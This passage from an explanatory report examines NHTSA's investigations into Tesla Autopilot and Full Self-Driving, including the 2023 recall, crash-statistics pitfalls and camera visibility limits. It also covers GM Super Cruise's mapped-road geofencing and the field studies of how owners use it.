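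In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In 78%, the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before the crash.

One of the fatal crashes closely resembles Williston. In July 2023, a 2023 Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, drove at highway speed into the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene, and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Four months earlier, a 2022 Model Y in North Carolina had hit a child getting off a school bus, who was airlifted to hospital with serious injuries. NHTSA judged that both the child and the bus would have been visible.

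The braking and steering figures do not measure how often people who use Autopilot stop paying attention, because they cover only crashes and leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time. NHTSA also published no comparison with frontal crashes in which people were driving without automation, and some of those drivers also fail to brake. Its better evidence is that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement, and that they reacted late or not at all across all versions of Tesla's hardware. A driver could therefore satisfy Autopilot's checks without watching the road.

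NHTSA did not break down the 211 crashes by road type in what it published, so it is unknown how many a limit on road type would have prevented. Such a limit would have kept Autosteer off at Warrenton, where the highway had crossing traffic, and probably in North Carolina, since school buses rarely let children off on controlled-access highways. It would not have helped a driver approaching a fire truck parked on a controlled-access highway.

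### Wet roads and cancelled steering

In the 145 low-traction crashes, Autosteer was on when the car lost its grip, often on a wet road. The car generally left its lane almost at once, and often hit a barrier or another object. NHTSA notes that this use was outside Tesla's recommendations, so the weather and road surface put these drivers outside the stated domain. As with fog, a geofence would not prevent this on an approved motorway. To enforce this part of the domain, a car has to detect rain, standing water or poor grip, and then slow down or refuse to engage.

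The 111 override crashes began when the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, which resists smaller movements. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control stayed on, so a driver who had not meant to take over could be in a car that was still holding its speed but no longer steering. Of the 55 crashes of this type in the detailed analysis, 43 came less than five seconds after the override. Human-factors researchers call it mode confusion when a person is wrong about which functions are on. It can happen on any road, so fixing it means changing the controls and alerts.

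### Weak monitoring and "permissive operating capabilities"

NHTSA's central finding was that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". The engagement system is the set of sensors and alerts meant to keep a driver attentive. NHTSA did not define "permissive operating capabilities", but its closing summary links the problem to Autopilot's high control authority (how much of the driving it takes over), the ease of switching it on, and its use in conditions that Tesla advised against. Drivers came to expect more of the system than it could do, and NHTSA found that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

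NHTSA had earlier told the NTSB that it planned to wait for defect trends or malfunctions. In EA22002, it instead treated the design as defective because of how people could be expected to use it. This reasoning is close to the NTSB's argument about foreseeable misuse, although NHTSA still did not say that a Level 2 system must enforce its operational design domain.

NHTSA also called Tesla an "industry outlier". It had compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems on control authority, operational design domain, detection of objects and events, driver engagement, ease of engagement and name. NHTSA's published comparison gives details on only some of these:

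- When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane centring and resumed it on their own, which makes it easier for the driver to keep steering a little.
- The name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other manufacturers generally chose words such as "assist" or "team".

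NHTSA did not publish which competitors restricted their systems to certain roads, or how strictly. The comparison therefore supports the claim that Tesla's design as a whole was unusual, but it does not support any estimate of how much Tesla's lack of road restrictions contributed.

A manufacturer can correct such a mismatch by monitoring drivers more closely or by narrowing the conditions in which the system operates. Tesla chose closer monitoring.

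### What recall 23V838 changed

NHTSA presented its concerns to Tesla in meetings from 16 October to 4 December 2023, where the two also discussed software changes that Tesla proposed. Tesla decided on a recall on 5 December and filed it a week later. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the legally required notice of a defect, records that the company acted "in the interest of resolving EA22-002" while "not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla still described the defect in terms close to NHTSA's, writing that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

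The recall covered 2,031,220 cars and every version of Autopilot sold in the United States up to 7 December 2023. Tesla sent the new software over the air, so owners did not have to visit a workshop. Cars with a cabin camera and one of the two newest Autopilot computers received it first, followed by older cars. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

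NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sets out the problems and the change that Tesla made for each:

1. **Mode confusion.** Tesla added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting on, a steering override cancels cruise control as well as Autosteer. The car then slows noticeably, which alerts the driver to take over.
2. **Use off the highway.** When a car approaches traffic controls on roads other than highways, the software now applies stricter requirements for attention.
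3. **Drivers who disengage straight after switching on.** Monitoring is closer in the first moments after Autopilot engages.
4. **Drivers who stop supervising later in the trip.** Ignored or frequent warnings can earn a driver a "strike", and three strikes make a "strikeout", in which Autopilot switches off. After three or five strikeouts, depending on whether a cabin camera is available, the driver loses Autopilot for a week.
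5. **Alerts that are easy to miss.** On the Model 3 and Model Y, the text is larger and higher on the central screen, closer to the driver's line of sight.

None of these changes prevented drivers from engaging Autosteer on particular types of road. Tesla wrote in the recall report that Autosteer was "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", unless it was running with a separate feature for city streets. But the remedy for use on other roads was stricter driver monitoring. Tesla told owners on its customer page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, that "neither the recall nor its remedy disables Autosteer". The only new lockout was for drivers who had repeatedly ignored warnings, and it applied on controlled-access highways too.

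The extra checks may also have missed some of the most dangerous places. Tesla's report mentions additional checks "while using the feature outside controlled access highways and when approaching traffic controls", but NHTSA describes stricter requirements only on the approach to traffic controls. The stretch of highway at Delray Beach had no traffic signals, and the stop sign was for the truck, so on NHTSA's description a Tesla making the same trip after the recall would probably not have triggered the stricter requirements. A Tesla at Key Largo might have triggered them, because there was a stop sign and a flashing red light.

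The stricter rule requires software that recognises the type of road, and Tesla could have used the same software to stop Autosteer from engaging. If the software mistakes a motorway for a side road, a stricter alert is a small annoyance, but a geofence that suddenly cuts off steering could be dangerous. The car can reduce that risk by refusing to engage at the start or by giving plenty of warning before it hands back control, so misclassification is a better reason to design the geofence carefully than to omit it.

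The value of Tesla's approach depends on whether the monitoring works. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people use automation, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can face the road and still be "a million miles away" mentally. If she is right, better monitoring will prevent some crashes caused by phones and dropped objects, but fewer of those caused by a wandering mind.

### The query into whether the recall worked

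On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether Tesla's remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists misuse, mode confusion and "usage in environments the system is not designed for" among the query's subjects. The agency therefore still had an open question about the use of Autopilot outside its domain after the recall.

NHTSA had several reasons to doubt the remedy. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, with no recorded injuries or deaths: nine frontal crashes, six losses of control on low-traction roads and five inadvertent overrides. When staff at its test centre covered the cabin camera and compared cars with the old and new software, they could not find a difference in when the warnings began. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after engagement, so NHTSA asked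 how permanent the remedy was.

The single-pull setting was another weak point. On cars that received the recall as an update, it was off unless the owner turned it on in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. A driver who does not understand the risk of mode confusion has little reason to look for the setting.

Tesla had also released software updates outside the recall, including one intended to reduce crashes from hydroplaning, when a car's tyres lose contact with a wet road. NHTSA had identified 145 low-traction crashes and wanted to know why this update was not part of the remedy. It has not published how much the update helped.

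Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving safety, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with". The optional setting and the test results give that criticism some support. No software update would prevent every crash, so the 20 crashes alone don't support it.

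The 20 crashes after the recall are also hard to compare with those before it. The supplemental analysis found 216 crashes of the same three types in about a year, or roughly 17 a month. Twenty crashes in four and a half months is between four and five a month, which looks like a fall of about three quarters. But Tesla was still rolling out the update during those months, and NHTSA's count was preliminary. Without knowing how many miles were driven on the new software, one can't tell whether the crash rate fell, or by how much.

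In a May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without Autopilot, and with and without the recall remedy, as well as counts of warnings, strikes and suspensions. It also asked Tesla to list every crash in which the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Tesla faced fines of up to $27,168 per violation per day if it did not answer fully.

Tesla's first response arrived on 1 July 2024. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2024) states that Tesla requested confidentiality for the entire response, so no public version exists. In August, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla another week, until 4 September, to send attachments to its answer about the updates outside the recall.

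As far as is publicly known, the query, RQ24009, remains open in late 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a listing of the agency's cases, still showed it as open in April 2026. The 2023 remedy stands until NHTSA decides.

### Why crash counts cannot rank manufacturers

Tesla has reported many more crashes than other makers of Level 2 systems. NHTSA did not rely on that comparison to judge whether Autopilot is more dangerous, because manufacturers learn about crashes in different ways.

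A Tesla can automatically notify the company of a crash over its mobile data connection. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to file a claim, and then collect information or inspect the car. A customer may never file a claim, or may not mention that the automation was on. A manufacturer that receives little data from its cars can therefore have few crashes on record because it never learned of the others.

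Tesla's data also has large gaps. To send crash data, the car needs mobile coverage and an antenna that survives the impact. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data only on crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt pre-tensioner or the mechanism that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. In US data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telematics had not reported to the company, and noted that Tesla misses even some severe crashes.

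Because of these gaps, Tesla's count is too low as a measure of all Autopilot crashes, but it may be too high in comparison with those of manufacturers that receive less data from their cars. NHTSA added that telematics did not fully explain the difference between Tesla and its competitors. There may therefore be a real difference in risk, but its size is unknown. NHTSA based its defect finding instead on what happened in each crash, including how long the hazard was visible and what the driver did.

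Late reports add to the problem. Under the Standing General Order, companies must report a crash within one or five days of learning of it, depending on the type of crash. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. According to NHTSA (2025), some reports came in a single batch and others over time, and Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In October the agency formally requested information (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). A crash count taken before a late batch arrives would make Tesla look safer than one taken afterward. NHTSA had also revised the reporting requirements in April 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025), so totals from before and after that change may not be comparable.

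Even a complete list of crashes would not be enough to compare manufacturers, because crash counts also depend on how far customers drive with the system on and on which kinds of road. A manufacturer whose customers drive ten times as far with it on should expect more crashes.

### Tesla's published crash rates

Tesla publishes the average distance between crashes with and without Autopilot, and has used these figures to argue that Autopilot makes driving safer. A rate per mile is better than a raw count because it accounts for how much people use the system. But NHTSA points out that Tesla typically counts only crashes with a pyrotechnic deployment, such as an airbag, so its rate isn't comparable with the rate of police-reported crashes for all US cars. If only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment, this difference could make Tesla's cars look more than five times as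 safe as they are.

Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids that error if Tesla counts both groups the same way, but it does not account for differences in roads. People are likely to use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than roads with junctions, and to do more of their manual driving in towns.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose Autopilot has no influence on safety at all. Teslas crash 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and once per million miles on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. Drivers do 90% of their Autopilot miles on motorways, but only 30% of their manual miles:

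- With Autopilot: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 crashes per million miles, or one every 3.6 million miles.
- Without Autopilot: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76 crashes per million miles, or one every 1.3 million miles.

Autopilot appears 2.7 times as safe, even though it has no effect on safety. If Autopilot made driving 50% more dangerous on both types of road, its rate would rise to 0.42, and it would still appear 1.8 times as safe. Weather could bias the comparison in the same way if drivers switch Autopilot off in heavy rain.

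This does not prove that Autopilot is dangerous. Tesla may be right that it prevents more crashes than it causes, at least on motorways, but its averages cannot show this. A fair test would compare similar cars on the same types of road, in similar weather, using the same definition of a crash. NHTSA's letter of May 2024 asked Tesla for the type of road in each crash, but it asked for mileage broken down only by model, hardware, date and software. Unless Tesla also supplied miles by road type, NHTSA could not calculate how risky Autopilot is on the roads that the manual excludes.

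## Tesla Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is one of Tesla's Level 2 systems. Called FSD Beta until 2024, it follows a route through junctions and city streets as well as along highways while the driver supervises. Tesla intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways but has advertised FSD as able to drive "almost anywhere". Whether FSD is inside its domain therefore depends less on the type of road and more on visibility.

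FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect what is ahead, and low sun, fog and dust can impair their view. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether the software detects when this happens and warns the driver in time.

### What the manual warns about and what the car blocks

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of the US manual for the Model S, lists situations in which the driver may have to intervene, including turns across fast traffic, construction zones, debris, and narrow roads with oncoming cars. Tesla adds that low light, rain, snow, direct sun or fog "can significantly degrade performance".

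Tesla warns drivers about glare, fog and dust but does not prohibit using FSD in them. The driver at Delray Beach was using Autosteer on a road that the manual excluded, but someone who uses FSD in fog breaks no such restriction. Tesla also gives no visibility distance below which drivers should switch FSD off, so they have to decide for themselves when fog is too thick. Its warning about "poor weather conditions" does not set the kind of measurable boundary that ISO's standard calls for.

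The limit that the car itself enforces depends on the state of its cameras. Tesla writes in *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, from the Cybertruck manual, that if something obstructs or blinds a camera, the car displays a message and the self-driving features "may not be available". Tesla names no weather in which the car always prevents self-driving from being engaged. Even thick fog is within the domain the car enforces if the software does not recognise it.

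### How degradation detection works

Teslas used to have a forward radar as well as cameras. The company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also sent cars a software update with what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver.

Tesla keeps the details confidential, but the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) refer to training images of fog, glare and airborne dust, to confidence values, and to the thresholds that trigger an alert. The software apparently uses the camera images to estimate the likelihood that something is impairing the view. If the estimate passes a threshold, the car alerts the driver, and in some conditions it may hand back control.

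Setting the threshold is difficult because bad visibility is rare. Suppose fog or glare seriously impairs the cameras in one minute out of every 1,000. A detector that recognises 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the clear ones would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. With a higher threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed after April 2023 to reduce false detections, which can make a car brake or slow down for no reason, and whether the changes made the software miss more real hazards.

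The alert also has to come early. At 60 mph a car covers 88 feet per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs almost 290 feet to stop, so a warning about a stationary car has to come at least 3.3 seconds before impact. If fog hides everything beyond 200 feet, even an attentive driver cannot stop in time at that speed. The car therefore has to warn the driver or slow down when it enters the fog, before there is any obstacle to detect.

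Poor images are harder to detect with cameras alone, because the software has to detect the problem from the images themselves. A car with radar can also check the camera against the radar, and if a vehicle appears only on the radar, the camera may be missing something.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in which a car with FSD on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one of the crashes, in November 2023, the car hit and killed a pedestrian. The car was a 2021 Model Y, and the crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona (Fortune, 2024).

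Three weeks later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) told Tesla that the drivers in these crashes may not have known that they were "responsible for selection of the operational design domain". Tesla's policy of leaving that choice to drivers can work only if they know it is theirs and can tell when conditions have become too poor for the cameras.

By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. On 18 March it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to the Reuters story *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, published by KSL. The number of cars under investigation rose to 3,203,754. NHTSA includes every Tesla in the United States that has ever had FSD activated, so some of these cars may rarely use it.

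NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

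Drivers can often see fog and low sun for themselves and should then take over, as Tesla could argue, but what they see is an imperfect guide to what the cameras can detect. A driver who has lowered the sun visor may see better than a camera facing straight into the sun. FSD may also drive smoothly through fog for several minutes because nothing is in the way, which can persuade the driver that the system is working reliably.

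NHTSA has not published a per-mile comparison of Full Self-Driving and manual driving in fog and glare, and its count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying these crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

NHTSA narrowed the alleged defect during the investigation. In October 2024 it described a failure of FSD's engineering controls "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In March 2026 it described a failure to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver. If NHTSA confirms the narrower defect, Tesla might be able to fix it with earlier and clearer warnings, without blocking FSD in thick fog. Drivers would then still decide whether to use FSD in those conditions, as they did with Autopilot after the 2023 recall.

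### Tesla's update and its claims about glare

Tesla reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. The timing suggests a connection, although NHTSA does not give Tesla's reason for the update.

Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. This is weak support for the update, because by Tesla's own analysis it would have made no difference to the other six, and the three it affected might still have happened. In the summary that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) wrote that its concerns covered the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". At that point the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

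According to NHTSA, Tesla has also said publicly, including on an earnings call in April 2025, that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The term suggests that the software uses raw readings from the camera sensor instead of a processed picture. This could plausibly help with glare, because a sensor may record detail that ordinary image processing loses in a very bright scene. It is less likely to help with fog and dust, which scatter or block the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and for a list of the cars and software versions that have the feature.

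Radar's longer waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does. Elon Musk's objection is that radar and cameras can conflict. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla dropped radar.

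The Delray Beach crash partly supports Musk's argument, because the car's radar and camera never produced matching detections of the truck. A second sensor helps only if the software can use it well when the first one fails. But that crash happened in clear weather, so it is a poor test of radar's value in fog. The crashes in EA26002 happened in conditions where a second kind of sensor should be most useful.

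NHTSA is looking into what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In July 2026 NHTSA asked for the related emails, test records and technical reports, writing that the document appeared relevant to Tesla's understanding of those limits. The document is not public. Electrek believes it almost certainly contains evidence that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, which may be right, but the title alone is weak evidence of that.

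### Alerts and advertising

Because FSD leaves so much to the driver, its warnings have to be hard to miss. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A few months earlier, it had made Autopilot's warnings more prominent as part of the 2023 recall. A quieter alert may annoy drivers less if many of the alarms are false, but a driver who is looking at the road or at a phone is more likely to miss it. NHTSA has asked which studies or tests led Tesla to change the FSD alert.

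Tesla's advertising has also given drivers a very different impression from its manual. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk also wrote on X that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video stating that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla whether each of 15 statements, including these two, was accurate and whether it implied more capability than FSD has.

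The agency had raised the issue before. In April 2024, Tesla cited its manual, the car's displays and a YouTube video with about 212,500 views as evidence to NHTSA that it told drivers to stay vigilant. The next month, Gregory Magno, an NHTSA division chief, emailed Tesla a list of posts that conflicted with that advice and asked the company to bring its public messages into line with its instructions. One was Tesla's repost of a video in which the driver kept his hands off the steering wheel, except to turn a thumbwheel when the car told him to hold the steering wheel. It had 50.3 million views.

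NHTSA cannot tell from view counts what the drivers in the nine crashes had seen or believed, so it cannot use them to blame the advertising for those crashes. But more owners have probably seen such posts than have read the manual's page about fog.

### What Tesla still has to answer

NHTSA asked which visibility conditions FSD tolerates, which make it hand back control, and which it cannot recognise. It also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The answers could replace a general warning about poor weather with specific limits, including distances that an engineer could test.

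Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The extension covered the "Radar Saves Us" material, the data on individual crashes and the technical records on photon counting. Tesla's answers about when FSD hands back control and why the company changed the alert were still due on 12 August.

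The public may never see Tesla's full answers to NHTSA. In December 2024, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep the marked parts of the company's first response confidential "in perpetuity". Tesla argued that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. A later response was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Protecting software designs is a legitimate concern, but drivers have to judge when FSD can cope with fog, and for that they need at least the distances.

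### Smart Summon: blocked cameras at low speed

Tesla had more success with a related problem in Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call the car across a car park from a phone. NHTSA opened investigation PE24033 into the feature in January 2025 and closed it on 3 April 2026. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that 97 of the 159 incidents were crashes, mostly into gates, bollards and parked cars, and that nobody was hurt. In at least two crashes, snow had partly or completely covered the forward cameras and the car had failed to detect the blockage.

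Tesla released six software updates during 2025. Four of them improved the detection of blocked cameras, including two that addressed snow or condensation blockages the software had missed. NHTSA then closed the case without a recall. It cited the low number and severity of incidents among millions of sessions, and said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

Tesla can therefore improve a check on its cameras quickly, but the task was easier for Smart Summon than it is for FSD. Snow on a lens is there before the car sets off, so the software can keep the car from moving. At walking pace, the car can also stop within a few feet if the view gets worse. On a highway, the cameras may be clear when the driver engages FSD and useless a minute later, and stopping in the lane creates a new danger. NHTSA's decision on Smart Summon therefore gives little indication of whether updates will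 be enough in EA26002.

### Traffic violations on ordinary roads

Another investigation concerns how FSD behaves when visibility is not the problem. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened PE25012, which covers about 2.88 million Teslas, after linking FSD to 58 incidents, including some in which cars ran red lights or crossed into opposing lanes. According to Electrek (2026), the agency had counted 80 violations by December, most of them from drivers' complaints. NHTSA said in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it would assess how well FSD detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. Tesla obtained several extensions, and NHTSA (2026) gave it until 13 April 2026 to submit part of its answer.

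Systems that engage only on motorways rarely encounter red lights, but Tesla designed FSD for roads that have them, so these drivers were not misusing it by engaging it there. If the allegations are right, FSD failed inside its stated domain, and blocking its use outside that domain would not prevent such failures. Tesla would have to improve the software or withdraw it from the junctions and roads it handles badly. Drivers' complaints cannot show how often FSD makes these errors.

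### Fatal crashes in redacted filings

Several press reports in autumn 2026 described fatal crashes for which Tesla's own filings to NHTSA state that driver assistance was engaged:

- A 2024 Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri, and its driver died, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*.
- A Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed a man, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*.
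- Two fatal crashes involved Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, notes that Tesla redacted the reasons.

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added cases from redacted federal records. As the headline suggests, it can be unclear even which system was on, which matters because Tesla states different domains for Autosteer and FSD. Without the redacted details, these crashes cannot count as evidence about glare, fog or dust. The Missouri crash happened on an interstate, where a geofenced system could also have engaged.

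A report that FSD was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash. In its visibility investigation, NHTSA counts any crash in which FSD was on at some point in the 15 seconds before impact, so the driver may already have taken over. In another fatal crash, a Model 3 hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot. A filing that recorded only that the system was engaged would not have shown this.

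## General Motors Super Cruise: hands-free driving only on mapped highways

General Motors (GM) launched Super Cruise in 2017 on the Cadillac CT6. It is a Level 2 system, like Autopilot, but GM lets it steer only on roads the company has mapped and approved. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel there but must keep watching the road. By April 2026 customers had driven 1 billion hands-free miles in nearly 750,000 vehicles, according to GM (2026).

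The map originally covered only freeways. GM has since extended it several times, and it now includes roads with junctions, driveways and oncoming traffic.

### What the car checks before it engages

Super Cruise adds steering to adaptive cruise control. OnStar's *Super Cruise* explains that the system checks the car's position on a map, the lane markings, and the driver's head and eyes, as geofenced systems usually do. GM built the map with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The driver sets the speed through the cruise control, and the system also works in stop-and-go traffic.

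*Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues at GM and the University of Michigan, examined how owners use the system. The study, partly funded by NHTSA, used 14 months of data sent by 2,642 CT6 sedans up to April 2021. To engage Super Cruise, a driver had to be on a compatible road with adaptive cruise control on, the lane lines detected and the car centred in its lane. Drivers used Super Cruise for 45% of the distance on which all these conditions were met, but for only 18% of their total motorway distance. The conditions were therefore met on roughly 40% of motorway distance. They were unmet on part of the rest because drivers chose not to switch on adaptive cruise control.

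The owner's manual advises against using Super Cruise in complex or uncertain conditions, and drivers partly follow that advice. Their odds of engaging the system were 25% lower in heavy rain than in dry weather. GM thus enforces limits on the type of road but, like Tesla, leaves much of the judgement about weather to the driver.

### When the mapped road ends or the driver looks away

When the car leaves the mapped network or loses the lane lines, a light bar on the steering wheel flashes red and the driver has to steer. In the CT6 study, drivers took control an average of 2.8 seconds after such a request. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 280 feet in that time.

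A driver who looks away for too long gets a gentler warning first:

1. The light bar flashes green to prompt the driver to look at the road.
2. If the driver does not respond, it flashes red and the driver must take over the steering.
3. If the driver still does not respond, the alerts escalate and the car may slow down. The driver cannot use Super Cruise again until the next time the car is started.
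4. If there is still no response, the car stops in its lane.

In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues followed 5,829 cars from the 2021 model year and found at least one green-light reminder in 49% of engagements. Drivers resolved 90% of those cases before the car asked them to take over. Of the takeover requests, 2.1% led to a lockout, and 19 cars stopped in their lanes.

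In the CT6 study, 32% of the cars whose drivers used Super Cruise had at least one lockout. Six of the cars stopped in their lanes, and two of those had been travelling at over 60 mph in the preceding minute. A stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, although stopping may be better than continuing with an unresponsive driver.

System limits, such as missing lane lines or the end of the mapped road, caused 58% of takeover requests, while 24% followed an attention reminder. LeBlanc and colleagues found more hard braking than expected after requests that were unrelated to attention and occurred away from motorway exits, but not after those at exits. They could not tell whether the driver or the car had braked. A plausible explanation is that drivers expect a takeover request at an exit but are surprised by one caused by worn lane lines.

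### How the network grew

| Period | Approximate network | Roads added |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 130,000 miles | Freeways separated from oncoming traffic |
| 2019 | 200,000 miles | Divided highways with some junctions, traffic lights and railway crossings |
| 2022 | 400,000 miles | State and federal routes, some of them undivided |
| 2024–2025 | 750,000 miles | Minor highways between smaller towns, including some two-lane roads |

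The 2019 expansion, described by GM TechLink, weakened the protection against crossing traffic by adding roads that had a median but also occasional junctions and driveways, much like the highway at Williston. In 2022, GM began to include undivided roads, which also have no barrier against oncoming traffic. AP's *GM is nearly doubling the road miles* (2024) reported that GM was adding two-lane roads between towns.

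The limits also depend on the car. According to Motor Authority, the Cadillac CT6 and XT6 and the Chevrolet Bolt EUV did not get the latest expansion, so two cars with Super Cruise can have different enforced domains.

GM's original limit on where Super Cruise could operate was partly a business decision. Walkup, speaking for Cadillac in AutoVision News' *Cadillac Super Cruise 101*, said hands-free driving was technically possible on other roads, but that a targeted approach would build confidence among consumers and regulators.

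GM has said little about how it validates a road before adding it. Anantha Kancherla, the vice president in charge of driver assistance, said that lidar mapping gives the company "an operating domain where we are confident in Super Cruise's abilities", according to GM. A lidar scan can record lanes and bends accurately, but not how often trucks pull out of a farm. GM does not appear to have published its criteria, such as how many driveways a road may have or how far ahead a driver must be able to see. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it holds a two-lane road to the same standard as a freeway.

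There is also little usage data from the newer roads. In the study of 2021 models, only 6% of the miles driven with Super Cruise on were on divided roads other than motorways, and none were on undivided roads. The researchers had scheduled a further study of 10,000 cars from the 2025 model year to cover those roads.

GM plans a system that lets drivers look away from the road. InsideEVs (2026) reports that it will debut on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, and Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) adds that GM intends to offer it on its big pickups and SUVs.

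### What GM's crash data can show

*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs with and without Super Cruise. GM funded the work and employed three of the five authors. The researchers matched cars to police reports from 12 states and found 276 relevant crashes on roads where Super Cruise can operate. Of these, 18 involved cars with Super Cruise and 258 involved similar Cadillacs without it that had the same crash-avoidance features. No comparison showed a statistically significant difference.

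The researchers also checked whether Super Cruise was on at the time. They could establish this for eight crashes of a type that the system might affect, and it was on during or around one of them (12.5%). By comparison, the system was on for 18% of the motorway distance driven. Eight crashes are too few to reveal a benefit, because even if Super Cruise had no effect on safety, there would be a 20% chance (0.82 to the power of 8) that none of the eight involved it.

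A larger sample of the same kind would still not measure the value of the geofence, which is meant to prevent crashes on roads where Super Cruise cannot engage, because the study did not include crashes on those roads. It also would not isolate the effect of driver monitoring, because every car with Super Cruise also had the driver-monitoring camera.

The two field studies recorded no crashes severe enough to trigger GM's automatic crash notification in about 4.5 million miles with Super Cruise on. By the statistical rule of three, that is compatible with a true rate of up to one per 1.5 million miles. The comparison CT6s without Super Cruise had no such crashes on the same roads either.

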